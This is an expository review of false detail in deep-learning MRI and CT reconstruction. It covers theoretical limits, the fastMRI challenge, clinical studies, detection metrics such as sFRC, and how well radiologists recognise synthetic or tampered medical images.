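*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete theory of these errors so far. It describes a hallucination as a detail d that a method wrongly transfers to a true image x, so that it returns x + d. The detail can add a structure, such as a cyst, or remove one, such as a blood vessel.

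Their main results depend on the assumptions that the forward model is known, the noise is additive and stays below a known size ε, and the method is consistent and returns only realistic images. The assumption of realistic images is the hardest to check, because no general test can establish whether an image is realistic.

With these assumptions, a method can transfer a detail only if the scanner barely registers it:

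‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

The double vertical bars denote the size of the difference between the two sets of measurements. The recorded measurements lie within ε of f(x), because x is the true image. They also lie within ε of f(x + d), because the method is consistent. So f(x) and f(x + d) are at most 2ε apart. Without noise, the detail must lie entirely in the null space, like the change from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

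A further theorem gives the exact conditions for this transfer. Suppose two patients are identical except that one has a cyst, and that noise can make their measurements coincide. If a method reconstructs the cyst accurately from those measurements, it will also draw the cyst for the patient who doesn't have one. Conversely, a method that transfers the cyst must be accurate for the patient who has it. "Accurate" here means that the error is at most η, a chosen limit no greater than half the size of the cyst, across the relevant range of noise. The method must also return the image with the cyst exactly for at least one noise value.

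In the two-pixel example, a method that always gets (10, 0) right must get (0, 10) wrong, because both images give the same reading. *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025) had already shown that a method that does too well on one image can transfer its details to another. Iagaru and colleagues add the converse for consistent methods and extend the analysis to nonlinear forward models.

They also prove that a consistent, realistic method cannot transfer a detail larger than the kernel size, because the true image and the reconstruction both belong to the same feasible set. In the example, no false detail can be larger than 14.1. The guarantee fails if the method returns something unrealistic or inconsistent, or if the patient's anatomy lies outside the set the researchers considered realistic.

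Small hallucinations, meaning any size below half the diameter of the feasible set, are unavoidable for two groups of methods that return realistic images:

- methods that are very stable, so that their answers hardly change when the noise changes;
- consistent methods whose answers for a given measurement are all close together, including every consistent method that returns only one image.

"Unavoidable" here means only that the method would produce such an error for at least one realistic body, which may be rare. The theorem does not establish how often patients are affected, which requires experiments and measures such as the one in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026). "Small" can also mislead, since half the diameter may be the size of a tumour if the scan leaves a large gap.

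The result about stable methods and Granstedt and colleagues' association of hallucinations with instability can both be right. An unstable method may turn a little noise into a false structure, while a very stable one produces nearly the same image of two bodies whose measurements differ slightly, so it loses the difference between them. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise during training, a common way to make models more stable, does not protect against hallucinations. The remedies that do not depend on the method are collecting better measurements or correctly narrowing down which images are realistic.

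### Checking without the true image

Iagaru and colleagues turn the theory into two short algorithms that estimate the feasible set for a new scan. Neither needs the true image or a reconstruction. The first applies the forward model to each image in a large collection and keeps the images whose simulated measurements match the new scan to within the noise. The second finds the two kept images that are furthest apart. Half the distance between them is a lower limit on the worst-case error of any method for that scan. A person can look at the pair and judge whether the difference matters.

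For example, suppose the reading is 10 and the collection contains (9, 1), (5, 5), (2, 8) and (7, 7). The first algorithm rejects (7, 7). The largest remaining distance is 9.9, between (9, 1) and (2, 8), so no method can guarantee an error below half that, about 4.9. The true limit is 7.1, and the estimate is too low because the collection lacks the extremes, (10, 0) and (0, 10). As the collection grows, the estimate rises toward the true limit, provided the collection eventually covers every kind of realistic image. Because the estimate can be too low, a small value does not show that a scan is safe, although a large value is a warning.

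A simple test on handwritten digits supported the theory. Iagaru and colleagues trained the same network three times to enlarge blurred, low-resolution digits, using a different amount of noise each time. Without noise, no two training digits had identical low-resolution versions, so the kernel size was zero, and the network produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images. Hallucinations appeared with moderate noise and became worse and more frequent with more noise; in one case, a 4 became a 9.

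Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data, with eightfold acceleration. Even the closest pairs of measurements were too different to pass as the same scan with different noise. The researchers judged this partly from the output of a U-Net, which still reproduced details that distinguished the two brains. The algorithm therefore could not be used to assess hallucinations in these scans, and it could not calculate the theoretical upper limit on false detail for a real brain scan.

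The search did work on satellite images, because each low-resolution pixel depends only on a small area of the ground. The researchers could therefore cut 179 images into more than 160,000 small patches and look for matches among them. This would be much harder with MRI, where each reading depends on the whole slice.

For brain scans, they used a manual check that tests one suspected detail at a time. Suppose a radiologist wants to know whether a reconstruction could have missed a cyst. The check has four steps:

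1. Confirm that the reconstruction is realistic and fits the measurements.
2. Take a cyst from another patient's image and work out what would have to change for it to appear in this one.
3. Keep only the part of that change that lies in the null space, and blend it into the reconstruction.
4. Look at the result.

If the new image still shows a realistic cyst after the measured part is removed, the measurements cannot rule the cyst out. If removing the measured part ruins the cyst, the scanner would have registered a real one, and a method consistent with the measurements could not have missed it. The check requires a linear forward model, and the blending makes the image fit the measurements slightly less well.

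Iagaru and colleagues used this to build a realistic brain image with a pineal cyst that barely affected the accelerated scan's measurements. When they simulated a scan of that image and gave the measurements to the U-Net, it returned a brain without the cyst. If a patient really had that cyst, the reconstruction would have erased it. When they tried a larger mass, much of it lay outside the null space, so the pasted version looked quite unlike the original, and it was unclear whether the result was realistic.

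They also built 2,000 pairs of brain images by swapping the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, and analysed the 1,686 that passed their filters. The U-Net's worst-case error was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum, but of the same order of magnitude. This supports the theoretical minimum, although the test covered only one network and one artificial kind of change.

### Showing several answers

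Under the theorem about unavoidable hallucinations, a consistent method can avoid them only by returning several images that differ enough to reflect what the measurements don't determine. Diffusion models can produce a new image on every run, but they usually produce the most likely ones. If a torn ligament appeared in 2 percent of a model's reconstructions, three runs would have only about a 6 percent chance of showing it.

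In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) search directly for the less likely images. Their method starts from an existing MRI reconstruction and selects regions that might contain an abnormality, either automatically or from a box that a doctor draws. It then changes the image step by step to make those regions look as different as possible from the earlier versions, as measured by a neural network trained to detect abnormalities. After each step, it limits the total change and restores the scanner's actual readings in k-space, so every version fits the same data. This takes about three seconds per image, while a diffusion model can take several minutes.

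The test used knee scans with the ten most common types of abnormality in the dataset. A separate detection program stood in for radiologists. It found more of the real abnormalities in sets of three images from the new method than in those from repeated runs of two diffusion models or from three separately trained copies of a conventional network. Its precision was similar or better, so the gain did not come simply from more false alarms. In one example, the initial reconstruction was too smooth to show a ligament sprain, but an alternative version showed it.

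A detection program is a weak substitute for a radiologist, though, particularly when another detector guided the changes. The version with hand-drawn boxes also had an advantage, because the researchers simulated the boxes by slightly shifting and resizing the correct locations. The alternatives show only what the data allow, not how likely each one is, so a sprain that appears in one version out of three does not mean the patient has a one-in-three chance of a sprain.

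The alternatives are probably most useful for deciding whether to scan further. Morshuis and colleagues suggest taking more measurements when the versions disagree too much for a confident diagnosis, and they think the method may be fast enough to use while the patient is still in the scanner. In the two-pixel example, one extra reading of either pixel would leave only one feasible image.

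## How often reconstruction errors occur, and which metrics catch them

The theory of feasible sets shows that some false detail is unavoidable, but nobody has a reliable general figure for how many patients it affects. To count the errors, researchers need a complete scan of each patient to compare with the accelerated one, and someone has to decide which differences could mislead a doctor. Most studies have instead scored overall image quality, and an image with a false structure can still get a very good score.

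### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

*Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known examples, which come from a competition in October 2020. For two tracks, researchers at Facebook and New York University took complete brain scans and deleted three-quarters or seven-eighths of the k-space lines, and competitors reconstructed the images from what was left. A third track also removed three-quarters of the lines but used scans from GE and Philips machines, although competitors could train their models only on Siemens scans.

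Eight groups entered. The organisers ranked the entries by structural similarity (SSIM) to the complete scans, and the top three in each track became finalists. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images in 18 cases, six per track, by how well each showed the abnormality, using the complete scan as a reference.

In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best ranking to the finalist with the highest SSIM. SSIM was less reliable for separating close competitors. The SSIM and radiologist rankings put the second and third teams in opposite order at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration, where the teams' average SSIM scores differed by only 0.001 and 0.002.

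Some of the finalists' images nevertheless contained false structures. In one fourfold case, two of the three finalists' images showed blood vessels that did not exist, next to a spot where the tissue had distorted the scanner's magnetic field. In other images, a model had replaced an abnormality with a normal-looking structure, such as a vessel or a groove on the brain's surface. This is probably more dangerous than an extra vessel, because a radiologist has no reason to re-examine what looks like a normal groove. Muckley and colleagues call such features unacceptable and report that the images containing them had high SSIM scores.

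As with the altered guitar logo, the error is too small to change the average score much. Suppose a 320 by 320 pixel image contains a false vessel 20 pixels long and 3 pixels wide. If SSIM compares windows of 7 by 7 pixels, 234 of the roughly 100,000 windows touch the vessel. Even if all 234 scored 0, the average would fall by only about 0.002. The top four teams in the fourfold track scored between 0.955 and 0.965, so a false vessel in one slice could hardly have affected who reached the final.

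One team set the air around the head to nearly zero, whereas the complete scans showed faint noise there. The difference wouldn't matter to a radiologist, but it lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, more than a hundred times the largest drop the false vessel could have caused. In the previous year's competition, one team built a separate model just to put the background noise back.

SSIM was even less informative because of how the teams trained their models. Three of the five teams that reached a final had trained directly for high SSIM, and the other two had used a closely related metric combined with pixel error. A high score therefore showed mainly that training had worked, and was not an independent check for errors that barely change SSIM.

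The competition does not provide an error rate, because a neuroradiologist chose the 18 cases to cover a range of conditions, with subtler abnormalities in the fourfold track, and the report shows examples of hallucinations without counting them. The organisers knew of no automated way to detect hallucinations at the time. Hallucinations occurred even in the best teams' work, and they were not confined to extreme acceleration. At eightfold acceleration, the more common complaint was lost detail, and several radiologists said they would not accept any of the images.

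Other standard scores have the same weakness. In February 2026, Iagaru and colleagues reported that PSNR, SSIM and normalised root mean squared error (the square root of MSE, divided by a measure of the image's overall brightness) could not separate reliable MRI reconstructions from hallucinated ones. All three scores average over the whole image. The researchers could tell the two apart when they measured the error only in the region of the suspected detail, but this method requires knowing which region to check.

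### False detail in hospital scans

The competition used experimental models. Hospitals now use commercial ones, and the most striking figures on these come from a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens Healthineers product that reconstructs MRI scans. Hakim and colleagues compared accelerated brain scans made with it against standard scans. Iagaru and colleagues quote the results as evidence that hallucinations are not rare:

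| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Image quality good or fair | 94.5% of cases |
| Quality improved or unchanged from the standard scan | 95.7% of sequences |
| Existing artifacts more pronounced | 27.3% of accelerated sequences |
| New artifacts introduced | 84.8% of accelerated sequences |

A sequence is one set of images made with particular scanner settings, and an examination usually includes several. The new artifacts were most common in the brainstem and deep grey matter. The accelerated images also showed some important regions less clearly, including the hippocampus and cerebellum.

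The 84.8 percent figure includes artifacts of every kind, meaning any image feature that does not correspond to the anatomy, even an obvious streak, so it is not a hallucination rate. It also doesn't show how many lesions the software removed, since a missing lesion may leave no visible artifact. Estimating the risk of a wrong diagnosis requires separate counts of the artifacts that could pass for disease and the lesions that disappeared.

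In two patients, artifacts appeared as new signals in the temporal lobes and might have been mistaken for disease, although the accelerated images looked slightly better overall and had less noise. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed no lesions there, so a radiologist who checked them would probably have avoided the mistake.

Less noise and false detail occur together for a reason. In *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, a Siemens Healthineers guide, Zeller writes that Deep Resolve Boost learned to remove noise but must also stay consistent with the scanner's raw data, so it tends to smooth regions that would have been very noisy in a conventional image. Zeller warns that this smoothness can mislead radiologists and technologists who trained on conventional images. Heavy noise in a conventional image shows where the data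 are weak, and smoothing removes that sign without improving the data.

Most commercial tools speed up scans two- to fourfold. Invented or erased lesions are probably rare at those settings, but few researchers have looked for them directly. Small lesions are the most at risk, yet only 27 of 93 studies of certified tools published up to mid-2025 clearly included a dedicated analysis of them. Another 29 did not, and 37 were unclear. By contrast, 87 of the 93 assessed how good the images looked.

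Brain metastases are a good test because they can be very small. In 33 patients with 94 metastases, five went undetected on AI-accelerated images. Those under 4 millimetres that took up little contrast agent were the most likely to be missed. However, this use of the technology was atypical because the scans had reduced resolution in both directions. Reducing it in one of those directions saves no time, so some of the misses may have come from a poor choice of settings rather than from the software.

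Learned reconstruction can also make lesions easier to find. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers examined scans of 47 patients, and detection of metastases improved when the software also increased the resolution. But the comparison was with another learned reconstruction, so the result does not show how either compares with a conventional image.

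Reconstruction sometimes changes what doctors conclude. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (2025) covered 33 patients scanned within 48 hours of brain tumour surgery, when the main question is whether any tumour remains. On the weaker of two scanners (1.5 tesla), learned reconstruction occasionally changed whether the raters thought they saw residual tumour. The changed readings may have been more or less accurate, and researchers would need later scans or tissue samples to find out.

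Studies of this size cannot rule out rare errors. If a seriously misleading error occurs in one examination out of 500, a study of 33 patients has about a 6 percent chance of including even one. If radiologists find none in those 33 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Even with 306 patients, the chance of including one is only about 46 percent, and the radiologists would still have to notice it.

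### Better-looking prostate scans

Researchers can examine more cases by replacing the radiologists with software. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) collected scans of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals and reserved 306 for testing. Expert radiologists had already marked the lesions that were likely to be significant cancer. The researchers simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration, then trained one network to reconstruct the images and another to find the marked lesions in complete scans.

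The researchers did not retrain the detector on reconstructed images because it might have learned to ignore the false detail they wanted to measure. They also point out that radiologists do not get special retraining for each new technique.

Because a patient can have several lesions, the score is the area under a curve of the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient, measured between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms. If the area uses a linear scale, a perfect detector scores 2.4, and dividing a score by 2.4 gives the average share of lesions found over that range. The table includes this conversion. "Simple" reconstruction means applying the inverse Fourier transform to the incomplete data.

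| Scan | Reconstruction | SSIM | Detection score | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Simple | 1 (the reference) | 1.58 | 66% |
| Fourfold | Simple | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Fourfold | Learned | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| Eightfold | Simple | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Eightfold | Learned | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

The learned reconstruction clearly raised SSIM at both speeds, but detection stayed well below the level for complete scans. van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that learned reconstruction produces attractive images but may reduce diagnostic accuracy. However, detection was slightly better with the learned reconstruction than with the simple reconstruction of the same data, though the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.37 at fourfold and 0.067 at eightfold). So the network did not make detection worse overall. Detection dropped when measurements were left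 out, and the network recovered little of that loss.

At fourfold acceleration, the network recovered 31 percent of the lost SSIM but only 14 percent of the lost detection score, so judging it by SSIM alone would have overrated it. At eightfold, the figures were closer, at 33 and 27 percent, so the contrast between appearance and diagnostic value is much clearer at fourfold.

The errors included false alarms as well as missed lesions. Counted by patient, the detector identified 84 percent of those with likely cancer on both the complete scans and the fourfold reconstructions. But among patients without likely cancer, false alarms rose from 25 per 100 on the complete scans to 46 per 100 on the reconstructions. In one of these cases, the reconstruction contained a faint break in brightness in the outer part of the prostate, and the detector marked it as a lesion. In another patient, the reconstruction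 obscured a real lesion.

Some of this loss may come from the detector rather than the images. A network trained only on complete scans may react to a slight change in texture that a radiologist would ignore. To check, the researchers showed an experienced radiologist pairs of images from 30 cases. The detector's output had changed the most after reconstruction in half of the cases and the least in the other half. The radiologist and the detector agreed only weakly about which pairs were inconsistent. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold. The confidence interval at fourfold ran from about −0.1 to 0.5, so agreement there may have been no better than chance.

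There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to a hospital's scanner. The researchers had only finished images, not raw data from the scanner's receiver coils, so they had to simulate the measurements. They also used only one type of image, whereas a radiologist looking for prostate cancer would normally have diffusion images as well. The study is good evidence that reconstructions should be tested on a diagnostic task, but much weaker evidence of how many cancers a commercial product would miss.

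### Searching patch by patch

A detector trained on prostate cancer can find only errors that affect the search for prostate cancer. Reader studies that ask about only one kind of lesion have a similar limit. Conventional equipment tests use phantoms, which are artificial objects containing simple shapes such as discs, wires and bars. These tests are no better suited to the problem, because a network that reproduces simple shapes correctly may still invent anatomy, such as a loop of bowel.

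*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, by researchers at the FDA, describes a more general search. The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. The method compares each reconstructed image with a reference image made from complete data, as follows:

1. Cut a small patch from the reconstruction and the matching patch from the reference.
2. Break each patch down into stripe patterns, from broad to fine, and sort the patterns into groups of similar fineness. On a plot of the patterns, each group forms a ring.
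3. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree.
4. Find the fineness at which agreement first drops below a standard cut-off.
5. If this happens too early, at or below a second limit called the hallucination threshold, flag the patch.
6. Move to the next patch and repeat until the whole image is covered.

The agreement for a ring q is

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ |F₁|² × Σ |F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the strengths of the stripe patterns in the two patches, and the sums run over all the patterns in the ring. The strengths are complex numbers, which also record where the stripes fall, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate.

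Suppose a ring has three patterns, with strengths of 3, 1 and 2 in the reference. If the reconstruction has 3, 1 and −2, the light and dark stripes of the third pattern have changed places, and agreement is (9 + 1 − 4) / 14 = 0.43. If the reconstruction has 6, 2 and 4, agreement is a perfect 1, because the formula ignores overall strength. This is useful when two methods produce images with different contrast. But agreement could also stay high if the software faded a lesion to half its contrast and little else in the patch had detail of the same size.

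Measuring agreement in each patch separately reveals local errors that may barely change a score for the whole image. If an image has 64 patches with equally strong detail, and 63 match the reference perfectly while one does not match at all, agreement is 0 in the faulty patch but still about 0.98 over the whole image.

The choice of threshold depends on which patterns are informative. Very broad patterns nearly always match, even in a patch with a hallucination. Very fine ones are mostly noise and hardly ever match, even between two complete scans of the same object, so a method that relied on them would flag almost everything. The FDA researchers therefore expected to find hallucinations in between, near the limit of the detail that the measurements captured. In their tests, that limit was about a quarter of the maximum level of detail that the pixels could hold for CT images with fourfold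 lower resolution, and about a third for MRI with threefold acceleration. The range would have to be recalculated for more aggressive acceleration.

The user can set the threshold using patches that experts have already marked as hallucinated. For example, if agreement in those patches always broke down below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is the finest possible detail, the threshold could be 0.25. The program would flag a new patch where agreement broke down at 0.2 and pass one where it broke down at 0.35. The user can also use the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues, but those require the scanner's forward model, which developers often lack, and a calculation that can need more memory than they have. Once the threshold is set, sFRC needs only the two images.

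The researchers tested sFRC on three tasks: sharpening low-resolution CT images, reconstructing CT images from too few X-ray directions, and reconstructing accelerated MRI scans. They report that it found hallucinated features in the CT images, including ones that differed in brightness, shape and size from the examples used for tuning. In MRI, its results agreed with the null-space maps. This agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods can be wrong in the same way about what counts as a hallucination, and the maps can also be used to set sFRC's threshold. sFRC also found false features in images from a conventional method without a neural network, so it is not limited to learned reconstruction.

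Because the method examines so many patches, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a CT scan has 100 slices, each with 64 patches, and the method wrongly flags 1 percent of faithful patches. A perfect reconstruction would then produce 64 false alarms. Raising the threshold catches more hallucinations but also produces more false alarms. The FDA researchers suggest plotting this trade-off as a curve, as is usual for diagnostic tests. They treat flagged patches as candidates for an expert to confirm, which seems right.

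A hallucination rate from sFRC depends on the threshold, the size of the patches and how much they overlap, so it has no fixed meaning by itself. It is more useful for comparisons under identical settings, such as between two models, between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of patient, or between threefold and sixfold acceleration.

### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2024, the Hallucination Index. It applies to generative methods such as diffusion models. The index compares the whole spread of images from repeated runs on the same data with a reference spread that contains no hallucinations, using a standard measure called the Hellinger distance:

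H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

pᵢ is the probability of outcome i in the reconstructions, and qᵢ is its probability in the reference. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no outcomes.

As a much simplified example, suppose a false lesion never appears in the reference but appears in 2 percent of the reconstruction runs, which are otherwise correct. The distance H is then √(1 − √0.98) = 0.10, and it rises to 0.54 if the lesion appears in half of the runs. Real images have far too many possible outcomes to list, so the spreads have to be approximated from a limited number of runs, and ordinary variation across the image also contributes to H.

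The FDA researchers rightly object that a measure of the whole image can miss an error in one small area, as SSIM does. They found sFRC more effective at detecting hallucinations, but they developed sFRC themselves, so their comparison is not the strongest test of it. The index also gives no location, so a radiologist who saw a high score would not know which part of the image to distrust. sFRC locates errors, but it examines one image at a time. If a generative method invents a lesion in 2 percent of runs, sFRC has to examine many runs to reveal that.

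Both measures need a reference, so they can be used only in tests before a product goes into use or on patients who agree to a second scan. A hospital that has replaced its standard sequence with an accelerated one no longer makes the complete scan that would expose an error. Its radiologists can still compare neighbouring slices and other sequences from the same examination, which is how Hakim and colleagues confirmed that the signals in the two patients' temporal lobes were not lesions.

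## How often radiologists notice altered or synthetic images

Where no complete scan exists for comparison, a hospital depends on its radiologists to notice false detail. Researchers have been measuring how well radiologists recognise altered or synthetic medical images since at least 2019, but they have set their readers different tasks, and reports of the results often confuse them. The tasks are:

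- noticing, without any warning, that a set of images contains fakes;
- labelling a whole image as real or synthetic;
- spotting a local alteration in an otherwise real image, such as an added or removed tumour;
- recognising a false detail in a reconstruction of a real patient's scan.

Anyone who reads accelerated scans needs to recognise false detail in a reconstruction, but there is very little research on this. Spotting a local alteration is the task most similar to checking an AI-edited photograph.

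### Noticing without a warning

In the most widely reported study, *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, March 2026), Tordjman and colleagues asked 17 radiologists from six countries to diagnose 154 radiographs (X-ray images) and rate their quality. Half of the radiographs were real and half were generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the radiologists did not know this beforehand. According to Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, the researchers also asked whether anything looked unusual. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41 percent) reported that the set contained AI-generated images.

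The 41 percent is a share of the radiologists, not of the fake images, but many people have misread it. A radiologist who suspected one odd-looking spine would count towards it, as would one who suspected 50 images. AI or Not (2026), a company that makes detection software, announced that radiologists had correctly identified "only 41% of deepfake X-rays" in the first review. The press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), may have contributed to the confusion. It states that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could refer to a share of the radiologists or of the images.

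With only 17 readers, the true share could plausibly be from about 20 to 65 percent. It is probably lower in routine work, where fakes would not make up half of the images and nobody would ask whether anything looked unusual. It may be higher now, because 76 percent of the participants had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic radiographs, and more radiologists presumably know this today.

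Local alterations seem to be even easier to overlook. In *CT-GAN* (2019), an early study of tampering with medical scans, Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists to diagnose 80 lung CT scans without telling them that tumours had been added to 30 and removed from another 30. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the scans with tumours removed. (The paper's summary gives somewhat higher success rates for the alterations, 99.2 and 95.8 percent, which don't match its table of results for the three radiologists.) They were right in 59 of 60 readings of the 20 unaltered scans, so a lack of skill does not explain the errors.

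Afterwards, only one of the three mentioned anything odd, some noise at the site of one removal. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the readers were so focused on finding tumours that they overlooked signs of tampering. That may be part of the reason, but a local alteration also leaves fewer signs to find. A wholly synthetic radiograph can look wrong anywhere, and Tordjman told RSNA that such images often have overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very uniform blood vessels. In an altered scan, nearly everything outside the altered area is still the patient's real image.

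### Labelling whole images as real or synthetic

Tordjman and colleagues then told the readers that some of the radiographs were synthetic and asked them to label each one real or synthetic. Average accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and individual readers scored from 58 to 92 percent. The study used 264 radiographs, 110 of them in a later phase, so the labeling phase must have reused the 154 that the readers had already seen, which may have helped them a little.

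The later phase used only chest radiographs, half of them generated by RoentGen, an open model built to generate chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 70 percent, and the difference from 75 percent could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The press release gives 62 to 78 percent as the range of accuracy on these images, but the study's abstract gives those figures as the 95 percent confidence interval for the average, so individual readers' accuracy may well have varied more widely.

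Accuracy alone does not show what kind of mistakes readers make. Four other measures do:

- sensitivity = fakes labelled fake / all fakes
- specificity = real images labelled real / all real images
- positive predictive value = fakes labelled fake / all images labelled fake
- negative predictive value = real images labelled real / all images labelled real

Sensitivity and specificity have to be read together. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists examined 150 MRI images of pituitary tumours, half of which a network had synthesised from other MRI images. Their specificity was 80 and 84 percent, but their sensitivity was only 17 and 20 percent. They labelled about the same share of real and synthetic images as synthetic, so their labels were no better than guesses.

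Radiologists did better in the study with the most readers. Cronshaw and Williams, at the University of Edinburgh, showed 20 synthetic and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, who recognised 75.0 percent of the synthetic images and 83.4 percent of the real ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, they did better on X-rays (91 percent) and ultrasound (88 percent) than on MRI (77 percent) and CT (70 percent), although the researchers did not consider the differences statistically significant. About three-quarters of the readers mistook one synthetic head CT for a real image. Because the study used many readers but only 30 images, its results are precise for those images but a weak guide to synthetic CT images in general.

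Years of experience made no clear difference in either study. Relevant specialist knowledge helped a little in the Edinburgh study, where radiologists with a matching specialty were right 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for the others. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* also reports this.

Images from newer generators are harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists each labeled 1,600 chest radiographs. Of these, 320 were real, and OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview had generated the other 1,280. The radiologists correctly identified 45.0 percent of the synthetic images (sensitivity) and 92.4 percent of the real ones (specificity).

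The models made half of the fakes from only a written description of the patient and the disease. For the other half, which Wang and colleagues call image-conditioned, the models also received a normal chest radiograph of someone of the same sex and similar age, and had to make it show the disease. The readers caught 56.1 percent of the text-only fakes but only 34.0 percent of the image-conditioned ones.

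Making an image-conditioned fake is much like editing a photograph. Wang and colleagues suggest that the real radiograph supplies convincing anatomy, contrast and noise, so the model has less to generate from scratch. The two models' results fit this explanation. Images from gpt-image-2 stayed closer to the original radiographs than the Gemini model's did (average structural similarity of 0.68 versus 0.61), and the readers caught fewer of them (30 percent versus 38 percent). Users normally want an image editor to preserve the original, but better preservation also seems to leave viewers with fewer clues that anything has changed.

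### Comparing two images side by side

In a second stage, Wang and colleagues showed each reader the image-conditioned fakes that reader had missed, each next to a real radiograph of a patient with the same disease, and asked which was fake. Readers were right 79.1 percent of the time for gpt-image-2 and 84.4 percent for the Gemini model, where guessing would give 50 percent. If readers either recognised the fake or guessed at random, they recognised about 58 percent of these gpt-image-2 images and 69 percent of the Gemini ones.

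Those figures are high for images that the same readers had already accepted as real. Wang and colleagues conclude that a real image for comparison makes subtle flaws easier to see. It probably does, but the readers had other advantages in the second stage. They knew that exactly one of the two images was fake, so a slight suspicion was enough to decide. They had also seen all the real radiographs in the first stage and accepted 92 percent of them, so they could sometimes pick the fake by elimination. Showing them the missed fakes alone a second time would have been a useful control.

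The results varied a lot between readers. On the gpt-image-2 fakes, the reader with 20 years of experience was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the reader with four years. Experience may matter more when readers have something to compare, but four readers are too few to establish that.

The comparison image also came from a different patient, and radiographs of two patients differ in many harmless ways. To find out what a model had changed, a reader would need the normal radiograph it started from, which would differ from the altered image only in those changes. Wang and colleagues did not test that comparison, although a person checking an AI edit can usually make it.

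### Spotting a local alteration

In the second part of the 2019 lung study, Mirsky and colleagues told the same three radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists had to tell real tumours from added ones and find where tumours had been removed. Their accuracy was 61 percent for additions and 39 percent for removals.

The figure for removals overstates how well the readers detected them. Counting each reader's answers separately, they identified 2 of 30 removal sites. Most of their correct answers came from the unaltered scans, where they recognised in 18 of 23 cases that nothing had been removed. A successful removal is probably harder to spot than an added tumour because it leaves healthy-looking tissue, as in some of the fastMRI images, and gives the reader nothing suspicious to examine.

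The study is old and had only three readers, so it is now mainly of historical interest. One reader learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several of the alterations, which raises the question of whether training would help.

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether training helps radiologists recognize altered mammograms. Five breast radiologists first judged whether each of 436 mammograms was real or altered. Half were real, and a neural network had added or removed signs of cancer in the other half. The radiologists then trained on 100 sets of three images: an original, its altered version, and an image showing the difference between them. Finally, they judged 440 new mammograms without seeing the originals. The table shows how often they were right before and after the training.

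| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised, before | After | Real images recognised, before | After | Overall accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% | 61% | 58% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% | 58% | 57% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% | 67% | 75% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% | 53% | 46% |

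Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training "showed promise", but the evidence is weak. Two readers recognised more of the altered images afterwards. One of them, with 13 years of experience, also mistook many more real images for altered ones, and so became more suspicious but not more accurate. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved overall, and the least experienced reader got worse. The training included no explanation or feedback, so training that did might work better.

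The mammograms also differ from a carefully confined edit because the network generated a complete new image each time, at a lower resolution than the original. The readers may therefore have noticed traces of the network's processing outside the altered area. As in Wang and colleagues' study, nobody tested whether the readers could find the alterations when they had the originals for comparison. The difference images would have made the alterations fairly easy to find.

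More recent studies suggest that local alterations can be very hard to recognize. *LesionStudio* (2026) presents a research platform that adds artificial lesions to PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, so that researchers know exactly what a good reconstruction should contain. A physician found 26 of 30 added lesions, along with 29 real ones. The physician's confidence ratings did not separate the added lesions from the real ones, with an area under the curve of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test had only one physician and few lesions, and the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.34 to 0.64.

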